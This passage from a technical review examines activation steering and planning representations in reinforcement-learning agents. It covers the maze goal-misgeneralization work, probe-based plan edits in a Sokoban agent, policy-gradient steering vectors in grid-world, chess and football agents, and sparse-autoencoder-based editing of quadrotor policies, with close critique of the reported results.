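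In these agents, shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with their yellow line. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some of their attraction to features of the first. This might help explain why the cheese agent still heads for the corner, if it learned to do that before it learned to follow the cheese. That is speculative, because the cheese agent had only one stage of training and no one has reported which habit it learned first.

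Other researchers have tried to keep agents from learning the wrong destination. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became more likely to seek the cheese as the area where it appeared during training grew, but the agents still relied on location until that area was quite large. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses the same kind of maze to test whether a language model's preferences can correct the agent's training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simplified version in which the cheese is usually in one corner and occasionally somewhere random. These methods change the network's weights, whereas the +5.5 edit leaves them unchanged and redirects the agent only while the edit is applied.

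## A Sokoban agent steered onto a different plan

Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent take a long route when a shorter one was open, though the boxes still had to reach the targets. Mini and colleagues instead chose a new destination for their maze agent and let the network determine the route.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent moves around walls on a grid, here 8 by 8 squares, and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by stepping into the box's square, and it cannot pull. A box in a corner is therefore stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent loses 0.01 points at every step and earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

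The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs all three of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels of 8 by 8 units, so the layer's memory holds 32 numbers for each square of the puzzle.

The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the results of its moves. Even so, it solves more levels if the researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start. In one set of levels, the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor with the nearest box. It solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without any idle steps, but needed three idle steps to do as well with 14-square corridors. This is consistent with the network using the time to work out a route, but other computations could also benefit from extra time.

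### Reading the plan from each square

To look for a plan inside the network, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction of the agent's next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe chooses between up, down, left, right and never. For each answer *k*, it learns a vector *w_k* of 32 weights and computes a score

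*l_k* = *w_k* · *g*

where *g* holds the 32 activations for that square in one layer. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. The probe has only 160 weights and sees a single square's activations, so it could hardly solve the puzzle by itself.

In the second layer, the probes' F1 scores for the four box directions were between 0.91 and 0.93. An F1 score has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the actual pushes with few false alarms. Probes that received the raw contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored only 0.40 to 0.42, so the network had already computed much of the information about future pushes.

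The probes' predictions for individual squares usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some test levels, the researchers left the agent off the board and the probes still read out such routes, so the activations were not just a by-product of choosing the next move.

### Writing in a longer route

Bush and colleagues then used the probe vectors for activation addition. To mark a square with answer *k*, they changed its activations to

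*g* + *αw_k*

This raises the probe's score for *k* by *α*|*w_k*|², so a strong enough edit will normally change the probe's prediction. Its effect on the agent's behaviour depends on whether the rest of the network uses the same information.

In one set of levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The researchers added the "never" vector to every square of the short path at every step. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto it. In another set, three boxes started next to targets and the fourth could go to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers added the "never" vector to the short route and the vector for the first push of the long route to the box's starting square.

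Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, the researchers took vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled them to a similar size, and applied them to the same trained agent. The table gives average success rates over five probes, with *α* = 1.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long path, trained probes | Agent takes long path, random probes | Box takes long route, trained probes | Box takes long route, random probes |
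|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in the agent-path levels, but their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some must have redirected the agent often and others hardly ever. Random vectors can succeed because each level has only two routes, so any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short route can send it down the long one. The box results in the third layer are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced the long route there.

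The edit succeeded less often when its strength, *α*, was very low or very high. Low values were too weak to change the plan, and Bush and colleagues suggest that high values pushed the activations outside their normal range. Marking two or three squares of the long route instead of one raised the success rate at low strengths and reduced it at high ones.

Leaving out the "never" marks reduced success much more for the agent's own path than for the box routes. The researchers suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares. The "never" marks may therefore have acted like imaginary walls that the network found its own way round. This explanation fits the box levels less well, since a direction marked on the box's starting square contributed more to success there.

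Edits with the probe vectors could also improve the agent's play. In another set of 200 levels, the agent failed every level when it had no idle steps, because it pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needed. Marking the entrance as a square to step onto, or marking the box to be pushed aside, let the agent solve levels in this set.

### A route that the reward discourages

When a shorter route is available, the unedited agent takes it, and training gave it a clear incentive to do so. Ten extra steps carry a direct penalty of only 0.1 points, compared with the 10 points for finishing, but they also delay later rewards. Training discounted future reward by 3% per step, so a ten-step delay reduces the present value of everything the agent earns afterwards by about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

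The long route is still much closer to rewarded behaviour than Cassie's backflip is. The agent must often have taken long routes in training, in levels where walls or boxes blocked the shorter ones. The edit changed which route it chose in a particular level. But the evidence is much better than for the backflip, because the researchers counted successes over hundreds of levels and required the agent to finish its task each time.

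The same edit also leads to different moves depending on where the agent starts, rather than triggering a fixed movement. If the researchers mark a box to go right while the agent is standing on its right-hand side, the agent has to walk round to the left-hand side, perhaps by going up, left and down, before it can push. By contrast, Merel and colleagues supplied the activity for their simulated rat's spin moment by moment.

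Bush and colleagues gave directions for only the first square of the long route. In their examples, the probes detected a connected route through the unmarked squares after four steps. The network had extended the edit into a plan, which it then carried out.

### How a similar network builds its routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to individual channels and weights in another DRC agent of the same size. They had trained this agent separately, for 2 billion steps, with a larger penalty of 0.1 points per step. They could read its plan without probes. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes right, strong activation at a square means that a box there will go right.

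They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold the future movements of the boxes, the agent or both. Some represent roughly the next 10 steps and others steps 10 to 50. So the network can store a plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across the same square later.

To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute their activations from the current observation. The share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

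They also edited activations at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different next action.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
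| Activations along box-probe directions | 82.5% |
| Activations along agent-probe directions | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the weakest evidence about planning, because they come from the channels that spread the next action across the grid. These channels feed almost directly into the output, so editing them is close to choosing the move by hand. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The test also counts only one action, whereas Bush and colleagues required the agent to complete a route and solve the level.

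#### Extending and erasing routes

The network uses the weights between its path channels to build a route. In a channel for pushing boxes right, one set of weights copies activation one square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker connections pass activation between channels for different directions, so a route can turn.

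Walls produce negative activation. The same weights carry this back along the route and erase a dead end, so an alternative can replace it. If two directions are active at one square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in one level, both routes stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing mechanism by making the negative activations positive when a neighbouring part of a plan was about to fade. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where competition between directions also weakens activations. In one level, the edited plan went through a wall.

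#### Why the shorter route usually wins

Activation spreads one square at a time, so a short route normally connects a box to its target before a long one does, and then suppresses the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels record a route's length or how much reward the agent would lose by taking it. They tested this in a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares by writing partial plans into the network's starting activations. The agent chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but chose the shorter one when the longer needed three more squares and the shorter needed two.

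This result comes from a single level, but it suggests how an edit can overcome a preference that the reward produced. Training seems to have set up a race between routes that short ones usually win, and the researchers gave the long route a head start. If Bush and colleagues' agent works the same way, their edits did not have to outweigh a stored estimate of how much worse the long route was.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. The network does extend possible routes, reject blocked ones and choose among the rest. However, it appears to choose by how strongly and how soon each route connects, so whether the label fits depends on whether this counts as evaluating plans.

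The same mechanism explains a failure on large boards, where activation fades before a route is complete. Suppose each square passes on 80% of its activation. After 15 squares, 3.5% is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the share passed on to 96%, leaving 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would make the activation grow with every square.

The researchers tried this on the real network, changing its weights rather than its activations. An appendix reports that a factor of 1.2 let the agent, trained on 10-by-10 boards, solve a 40-by-40 level. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that factor.

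### Planning in other agents

Bush and colleagues repeated their edits on a one-layer DRC, a nine-layer DRC, and a ResNet (a convolutional network with no memory between steps). The edits could redirect all three networks, although the nine-layer DRC and the ResNet needed vectors four times as strong. In the ResNet, the edits worked very well in the first layer, even though the probes read the plan more accurately in later layers. The layer where a plan is easiest to read may therefore not be the best place to change it.

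Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and route-extending weights in four more networks trained from different random seeds. They compared activations and weights but don't report repeating the interventions on these networks. Even in the main network, 21 channels remain unexplained, as does how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

All these agents have convolutional networks whose activations are laid out like the puzzle, and Sokoban's rules mostly involve neighbouring squares, so directions on a map are a natural way to store a plan. Bush and colleagues also looked for a plan stored as a list of actions, one for each upcoming step. Probes for these actions did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary probe results from a version of Pac-Man, but that game is also played on a grid.

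A walking robot's policy has no such map, so the Sokoban experiments give little indication of whether it contains a plan or where that plan would be. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behaviour in model-free agents with memory that search for resources and face predators in a large open arena. These agents would be a good test because researchers would have to find the plan without a grid of squares.

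## Steering vectors fitted to a new reward

Poupart and colleagues construct steering vectors without knowing what any unit represents, whereas Bush and colleagues had to find out how their Sokoban agent's network represents a plan before they could redirect it. Poupart and colleagues define a new reward for the behaviour they want, use it to score a few runs of the frozen policy, and calculate which change to the activations would raise the score. They tried this method, policy gradient steering, on a small grid world, a chess network and simulated football teams.

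### A fork with two routes

The grid world is a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the centre. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach the middle of the right edge. It can go round the top or the bottom, and either way takes four moves. The policy is a network with two hidden layers and 32 hidden units in total.

Training rewarded the policy only for reaching the goal, and the trained policy took the top route 43% of the time. Poupart and colleagues then introduced a new reward of +1 for reaching the goal by the top route and −1 for reaching it by the bottom.

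### Why subtracting activations fails

The usual way to build a steering vector is to subtract one set of activations from another. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) did this with pairs of prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used the difference between the averages of two sets of examples:

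*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

where *h*⁺ are activations from examples of the wanted behaviour and *h*⁻ are activations from examples of its opposite.

This works when the two inputs differ in the relevant way. The cheese vector came from comparing images with and without cheese. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) similarly compares inputs such as clean and corrupted observations.

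At the fork, however, the two inputs are the same. The network has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current observation. It outputs a probability for each action, and the program then samples an action from these probabilities. The activations are therefore the same whether the agent goes up or down, and the contrast is *h* − *h* = 0.

In practice, researchers average over whole runs. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which steers robot policies, describes a version that subtracts the average activations of failed runs from those of successful ones. Applied to the two routes, this gives a vector that isn't zero. Let *f* be the activations at the fork, *t*₁ to *t*₃ those at the next three squares of the top route, and *b*₁ to *b*₃ those on the bottom route. With one run of each,

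*v* = ¼(*f* + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) − ¼(*f* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃) = ¼[(*t*₁ − *b*₁) + (*t*₂ − *b*₂) + (*t*₃ − *b*₃)]

The fork has dropped out, and the remaining differences only reflect where the agent went after choosing.

These differences can even push the agent the wrong way. The agent has to move down to the goal from the last square of the top route and up to it from the last square of the bottom route, so the term *t*₃ − *b*₃ favours "down" over "up". The action probabilities that Poupart and colleagues publish for each square suggest that this term outweighs the other two. If so, adding the vector at the fork would make the bottom route more likely. In their experiment, contrastive activation addition lowered the share of top routes from 0.43 to 0.41, but this change is well within the variation between runs.

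A policy with memory could have different activations at the same fork if it arrived by different paths. But the contrast would still be zero at the first step of an identical maze.

### Turning scores into a vector

Policy gradient steering uses the actions themselves. For each action that the agent took, it asks how a small change in the activations would have altered the probability of that action, and weights the answer by the reward that followed:

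*v* = E[*ρₜ* (*Gₜ* − *b*(*oₜ*)) ∇*_h* log *π*(*aₜ* | *oₜ*)]

E is an average over all the recorded decisions. *Gₜ* is the new reward collected from step *t* onwards, with later rewards counting less if the researchers choose a discount. The baseline *b*(*oₜ*) is a typical return, and subtracting it reduces noise. The gradient ∇*_h* log *π*(*aₜ* | *oₜ*) is the direction in activation space that most increases the log-probability of the action taken. The ratio *ρₜ* is 1 if the policy generated the runs itself, and corrects for the difference between the two policies if another one did.

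Reinforcement learning algorithms use a formula to adjust a network's weights. Poupart and colleagues apply almost the same formula to the network's activations. They average the result into one fixed vector, which they add to the activations at every step.

For example, suppose a policy has two actions and two activations, and each activation is the score of one action, so the output weights form an identity matrix. If both scores are 0, each action has a probability of 0.5. The gradient for an action is a vector with 1 in that action's position and 0 in the other, minus the vector of the two probabilities.

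| Action taken | Gradient | Return | Gradient × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Down | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | (0.5, −0.5) |

The average is (0.5, −0.5). Adding it once changes the scores from (0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the probability of going up becomes

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73

The activations were (0, 0) before both actions, so contrastive activation addition would have produced a vector of zeros from the same data.

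### Setting the strength

A vector that is too strong can damage the rest of the agent's behaviour. Poupart and colleagues therefore set a limit on how much the action probabilities may change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy *π* and the steered policy *π*′:

KL = Σ*_a* *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*) / *π*′(*a*))

This is 0 if nothing changes. For small changes it is roughly ½*α*²*v*ᵀ*Fv*, where *α* is the strength and the matrix *F* measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the activations. Setting this equal to a limit *ε* gives

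*α* = √(2*ε* / *v*ᵀ*Fv*)

In the two-action example, *v*ᵀ*Fv* is 0.25. A limit of 0.1 gives a strength of about 0.89, which raises the probability of going up to 0.71. The actual divergence is 0.097, so the approximation is good here. The limit applies to an average over many observations, so it allows a large change at a few of them.

### Results in the grid world

In the main comparison, Poupart and colleagues chose each method's strength by trying several values on separate validation runs. They targeted the top route first and then the bottom one.

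| Method | Top route when asked for top | Bottom route when asked for bottom |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

COAST multiplies the activations by a matrix that favours patterns typical of the wanted runs. K-Steer trains a classifier to recognise the wanted runs from their activations, then changes the activations so that the classifier is more likely to recognise them as wanted. Both methods use the same labelled runs as the contrastive method, and neither can distinguish the two choices at the fork.

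Policy gradient steering changed both hidden layers, while the other steering methods changed only the second, so the comparison was slightly uneven. This doesn't explain the gap, because the agent still took the top route 81% of the time when Poupart and colleagues restricted policy gradient steering to the second layer.

The average varied erratically with the amount of data. It was 0.71 with 8 runs, 0.86 with 20 and 0.72 with 32. The main experiment used 20, so its result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Even so, one demonstration of each route was enough to reach 0.82.

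#### Comparison with low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning continues training under the new reward and can change all 484 weights and constants in the network. Low-rank adapters train fewer numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, so a rank-one change to a 16-by-16 matrix needs 32 numbers instead of 256. ReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns a low-rank change to the activations, and this change can depend on the activations' current values.

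Poupart and colleagues compared these methods at the same KL limit of 0.1.

| Method | Numbers stored | Updates | Top-route probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient steering | 32 | 1 | 0.80 |
| ReFT | 66 | 3 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 76 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning | 484 | 3 | 0.83 |

The standard deviations are between 0.03 and 0.07, so the ranking is uncertain. The steering vector's practical advantages are that it is small and easy to remove.

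#### A preference for going up

The published probabilities for individual squares reveal what the vector does. These figures come from the version built from one demonstration per route.

| Square | Probability of "up" | Probability of "down" | Change in the odds of "up" over "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.42 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.19 | × 4.9 |
| Top right | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.93 → 0.75 | × 4.7 |
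| Bottom right | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.02 | × 3.5 |

The vector favours "up" over "down" by a similar factor at all three squares. This is a mistake in the top-right corner, where the agent has to go down to reach the goal. There it now tries to leave the grid about four times as often. The average path grew slightly, from 4.36 to 4.51 moves.

So the vector appears to contain a general preference for going up rather than anything specific to the top route. That preference is enough because the start is the only square where the agent had a real choice. The formula also gives that square the most weight, since the gradient is small for an action the policy was almost certain to take. A maze with several forks requiring different moves would be a harder test of a fixed vector.

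### Chess moves learned from people

The chess experiments use Maia, a network that *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced to predict human moves. *Maia-2* (2024) explains that there are nine versions, each trained on games by players at a different level between ratings of 1100 and 1900. The experiments show how the vectors work in a larger network, but Maia learned by imitation, without a reward, so the results are not evidence about behaviours that reinforcement learning left unrewarded.

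Poupart and colleagues built one vector for each of three tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece stands in front. For each tactic, they used 40 puzzles and gave a reward of 1 for the correct move.

On new puzzles, the matching vector raised the log-probability of the correct move by 0.403 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 1.5. With all three vectors active, the average gain was 0.804, or a factor of about 2.2. LoRA and fine-tuning had similar gains in the combined setting (0.803 and 0.807), but they trained 46,080 and 663,552 parameters, compared with 1,152 for the three vectors. The ranking of the methods changed with Maia's skill level, and the vectors ranked last on the 1100 version.

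Poupart and colleagues interpret the combined gain as compatible objectives reinforcing one another, but it may instead come from overlap between the vectors. Each vector alone was limited to a KL divergence of 0.1, and divergence grows roughly with the square of a vector's length. Three unrelated vectors should therefore produce about 0.3 together, and three identical ones about 0.9. The combined vectors produced 0.69, so they probably overlap a great deal. They might all favour forcing moves, such as checks and captures, and adding them would strengthen that preference. Poupart and colleagues don't report applying the fork vector alone at a higher strength and testing it on pins, which would show how much of the gain is specific to each tactic.

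Each vector adds the same number to a channel on all 64 squares, so it cannot specify which piece should go where, and the network must still select the move. The vector's effect depends on the layer. A vector in the first of the network's six main blocks produced a gain of 0.417, while one of the same size in the part that outputs the moves produced only 0.093. The early edit's effect seems to depend on the later layers selecting a move that fits the position.

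### Football teams that learn to pass

The football policies did learn by reinforcement. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained teams in a simulator with eleven players a side. One shared network controls all ten outfield players, each acting on its own observation. The teams trained against a growing collection of other teams, and their style of play depended on the rewards and opponents they were given.

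Poupart and colleagues mainly steered a team named group_pressure, whose players crowd around the ball. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) gives an example reward for this style, with terms for scoring, staying close to the ball and the final goal difference, but none for passing. However, Song and colleagues also used rewards for assists in this kind of training, so some passes may have earned a reward.

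The new reward was for completed passes. At a KL limit of 0.1, the steered team attempted and completed about five times as many passes when playing against the original policy's style of play.

| Method | Passes attempted per match | Passes completed per match |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.8 | 6.0 |
| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 |
| ReFT | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| LoRA | 56.4 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 4.8 |
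| Policy gradient steering | 64.0 | 29.8 |

The team passed more often, but the share of passes that reached a teammate stayed at about 47%, as one would expect if the vector mainly raised the probability of actions the players already knew. The average goal difference fell from 0.2 to −0.4, though it varied too much between matches to show that the team had become worse. Song and colleagues had found that rewarding passes during training mostly produced unnecessary passes.

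Poupart and colleagues built three vectors, each from matches against a different team, and tested each one against all four opponent styles. Every vector raised the average number of completed passes against every opponent, including those it was not built from. The most effective vector came from the matches with the most passing, which gave the method more examples to learn from.

Other teams and behaviours were much harder to change. The next table shows the average number of events per match before and after steering with vectors built from each team's own matches.

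| Team | Completed passes | Possession regained | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| defensive_passer | 116.0 → 133.6 | 26.0 → 25.6 | 7.2 → 5.6 |
| flank_pass | 70.2 → 28.2 | 35.6 → 35.0 | 9.4 → 13.4 |
| group_pressure | 6.0 → 12.0 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 10.6 → 9.4 |
| offensive_passer | 49.2 → 64.4 | 40.8 → 42.6 | 23.6 → 15.2 |

Every vector in this table was meant to increase the behaviour, but seven of the twelve averages fell. The flank_pass team completed fewer than half as many passes as before. Each average covers only five matches, so many of the smaller changes could be chance, but the vectors show little sign of reliably controlling how often teams regain possession or shoot.

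It is hard to work out which of thousands of actions deserve credit for an event. Poupart and colleagues tried several discounts on later rewards. The team completed 29.8 passes when each step of delay cut a reward to a quarter of its value, but only 7.2 without any discount, about the same as the unsteered team's 7.4 in that test. A pass takes only a few steps, so a longer horizon gives credit to many actions that had nothing to do with the pass.

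### Does the vector uncover a behaviour or teach one?

The small size of the vectors suggests that the network already contains most of what the new behaviour needs. The grid-world vector has 32 numbers, while fine-tuning can change about 15 times as many. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of language models, notes that researchers widely believe steering vectors amplify existing computations.

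Size alone cannot settle the question, because adding a fixed vector is also a way of changing the network's parameters. If the next layer computes *Wh* + *b*, then

*W*(*h* + *v*) + *b* = *Wh* + (*b* + *Wv*)

so the vector has the same effect as new constants in the next layer. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, showed that constants can teach a great deal. They froze a network's weights at random values and trained only the constants of its hidden layer. The same random weights then supported seven image-recognition tasks, each with its own set of constants, and on most of them the network did about as well as a fully trained one. It had no skills to uncover.

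However, that network had 32,000 hidden units, and Williams and colleagues stress that the method needs very wide layers. A fixed vector for a network with 32 hidden units has far fewer adjustable values. Poupart and colleagues also made only one update, mostly from runs in which the frozen policy already showed the wanted behaviour some of the time. If a policy never goes up at the fork, its own runs contain no upward moves there for the formula to reinforce.

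In the grid world, the vector only changed a preference. The football result shows slightly more, because the group_pressure team had rarely passed before. But its players could already pass, and their passes were no more accurate afterwards.

Changing an agent's weights instead of its activations wouldn't necessarily be more like teaching it. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained only steering vectors in a frozen image generator and obtained larger gains than tuning the model with reinforcement learning had. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning had shifted a robot policy's activations, then added those shifts to the original policy. At the best strength, this recovered between 50% and 90% of the improvement on three sets of tasks. Further training of an already capable network may often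 do much the same thing as a steering vector.

A direct test would be to fit the same 32 numbers to an untrained copy of the grid-world policy, with a reward for reaching the goal by the top route. If the copy learned to reach the goal reliably, the vector alone could produce navigation. If it failed while the trained policy succeeded, the difference would have to come from the trained weights.

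## Quadrotors and robot arms under activation editing

Poupart and colleagues' fixed vector made their grid-world agent favour "up" even in a corner where it had to go down. Das and colleagues avoid this problem in their quadrotor experiments by using a second network, the steering network, to change the edit at every step. They call this method closed-loop affine activation editing (CLAE).

### The frozen policy and three new tasks

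Eight simulated quadrotors fly through a room that measures 10 metres in each direction and contains cylindrical obstacles. Each quadrotor runs a copy of the same frozen policy. The policy receives the quadrotor's state and goal, the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and nine measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles. It outputs the thrust of the four rotors.

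Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Activation Editing*, an earlier study of a policy with the same design, describe its training reward. The reward encourages progress towards the goal and penalises collisions and near misses, and a further term regularises the controls. In the later study, Das and colleagues set three tasks that this reward does not mention:

- **Velocity.** Each aircraft has to follow a changing velocity set by a separate planning program, and still reach its goal.
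- **Formation.** The aircraft have to fly in two groups of four, each forming a square with sides of half a metre.
- **Camera avoidance.** The aircraft have to stay out of view of three surveillance cameras, each with a range of 2.5 metres.

These tasks depart from the original training to different degrees. The policy already had to vary its speed to reach goals safely, so velocity tracking uses part of a rewarded behaviour. The original training may have penalised flying in a tight square, if the near-miss penalty applied at half a metre. It had no cameras, so it could not reward or penalise avoiding them.

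### Finding features to edit

CLAE edits a layer of 30 activations, the first point at which the policy combines information about the aircraft itself, its neighbours and the obstacles. Das and colleagues record these activations while the frozen policy flies and use the recordings to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE's encoder *E* converts the activations *x* into a list of features *ℓ*, and its decoder converts the features back into activations:

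*ℓ* = *E*(*x*),  *x̂* = *Dℓ* + *b*

Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ*_j* |*ℓ_j*|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction *x̂*. The second pushes features towards zero, so that only a few are active at once. This training doesn't use the three new tasks, so one SAE serves all of them.

To choose features for a task, Das and colleagues measure how strongly each one correlates with a relevant quantity, such as speed. They repeat this on several subsets of the recorded flights and give feature *j* the score

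*S_j* = mean |*ρ_j*| − standard deviation of |*ρ_j*|

where *ρ_j* is the correlation in one subset. Subtracting the standard deviation favours features with a consistent correlation. For example, a feature with correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 in two subsets scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while a feature with a correlation of 0.5 in both scores 0.5. The steering network may edit only the features with the highest scores.

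For the velocity task, the relevant quantities are speed and the components of velocity. For the formation task, they are the spacing of the aircraft and how closely each group resembles a square. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen policy doesn't directly represent camera avoidance. For that task, they choose features that correlate with sideways motion, changes of heading, progress towards the goal, clearance and collision risk. These features relate to manoeuvres that could help an aircraft avoid a camera, rather than to cameras themselves.

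A feature that correlates with speed may track it without influencing it, and the same may be true of a unit matched by Policy Dissection. This matters less here because the steering network learns by trial and error which edits help, and it can leave useless features almost unchanged.

### Rescaling and shifting at every step

For each selected feature, the steering network chooses a gain *m* and an offset *c*:

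*ℓ′_j* = *m_jℓ_j* + *c_j*

The other features stay as they are. The decoder converts the edited list into 30 activations, which replace the originals, and the frozen layers that follow compute the rotor thrusts. Because the decoder is linear, the new activations are

*x′* = *x̂* + Σ*_j* [(*m_j* − 1)*ℓ_j* + *c_j*] *d_j*

where *d_j* is the decoder's direction for feature *j*. CLAE is therefore a form of activation addition in which the directions are fixed but the amounts change at every step.

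A gain multiplies a feature and an offset is added to the result, so a gain of 3 and an offset of −0.1 change a feature from 0.2 to 0.5. No gain can change a feature that is at 0, but an offset can switch it on. Das and colleagues limit gains to between 0.5 and 10 and offsets to between −0.1 and 0.1. When they trained versions of the steering network without firm limits on its output, the aircraft often crashed.

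The steering network learns by PPO, the same algorithm that Li and colleagues used for their driving policy, with a new reward for each task. In the formation task, part of this reward measures how far a group is from a square. The program sorts the six distances between pairs of aircraft and compares the four shortest with the side *s* and the two longest with the diagonal √2*s*:

*E* = ⅙ [ Σ₄ |*d* − *s*| / *s* + Σ₂ |*d* − √2*s*| / (√2*s*) ]

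If the aircraft form a perfect square with sides of 0.6 metres instead of 0.5, every distance is 20% too long and *E* is 0.2.

In the camera task, the reward at each step is

*r* = −0.5*n* − *M* + *wg* − 2*k* − 50*C*

Here *n* is the number of cameras that have the aircraft in view, and *M* is a penalty that grows as the aircraft approaches a camera from the front. The term *wg* gives a small incentive to approach the goal, *C* measures the severity of a collision, and *k* is 1 if the aircraft collides and 0 otherwise. Ignoring *M*, a collision with a severity of 1 carries the same penalty as 104 steps in view of one camera. The cameras' range depends only on horizontal distance, so an aircraft cannot escape by flying higher.

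### Results over 1,000 configurations

Das and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 configurations. They compared CLAE with a fixed edit, which adds a constant amount along one feature's direction. They also tested an edit based on a linear probe, which makes the smallest change to the activations needed to bring the probe's output to a target, and a version of CLAE that used gains without offsets.

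| Method | Velocity error (m/s) | Formation error | Camera exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.322 | 0.280 | 3,597 |
| Fixed edit along one feature | 0.305 | 0.466 | – |
| Linear-probe edit | 0.294 | 0.315 | – |
| Gains without offsets | 0.318 | 0.276 | 3,453 |
| CLAE | 0.085 | 0.086 | 1,151 |

CLAE reduced all three measures by more than two thirds, while the other methods made little difference or made the behaviour worse. The fixed edit was nearly harmless in the velocity task, where 99.0% of episodes had no collisions. In the formation task, only 22.3% of episodes had no collisions, no aircraft completed its flight successfully, and they ended an average of 3.7 metres from their goals.

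A fixed edit is unsuitable for making quadrotors fly in a square formation. If the square is too wide, the aircraft on the left has to move right and the one on the right has to move left. Both run the same policy, so a constant push in one direction cannot correct them both.

In the camera task, CLAE raised the share of episodes with a collision from 0.9% without editing to 3.5% (4.5% in an earlier version of the paper). In the formation task, the share rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is less surprising because the aircraft had to fly close together.

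The exposure score adds up exposure over a whole flight, so an aircraft can lower its score by flying around a camera's field of view or crossing it quickly. CLAE produced both behaviours. In one example with dense camera coverage, CLAE reduced exposure to zero, but some aircraft stopped short of their goals. The average success rate fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 91.2%, so stopping short was probably uncommon.

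#### Which parts of the method matter

Das and colleagues used the formation task to test the parts of the method separately.

| Change to the policy | Formation error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.280 |
| SAE reconstruction without steering | 0.284 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.199 |
| Learned edits to all 30 activations | 0.797 |
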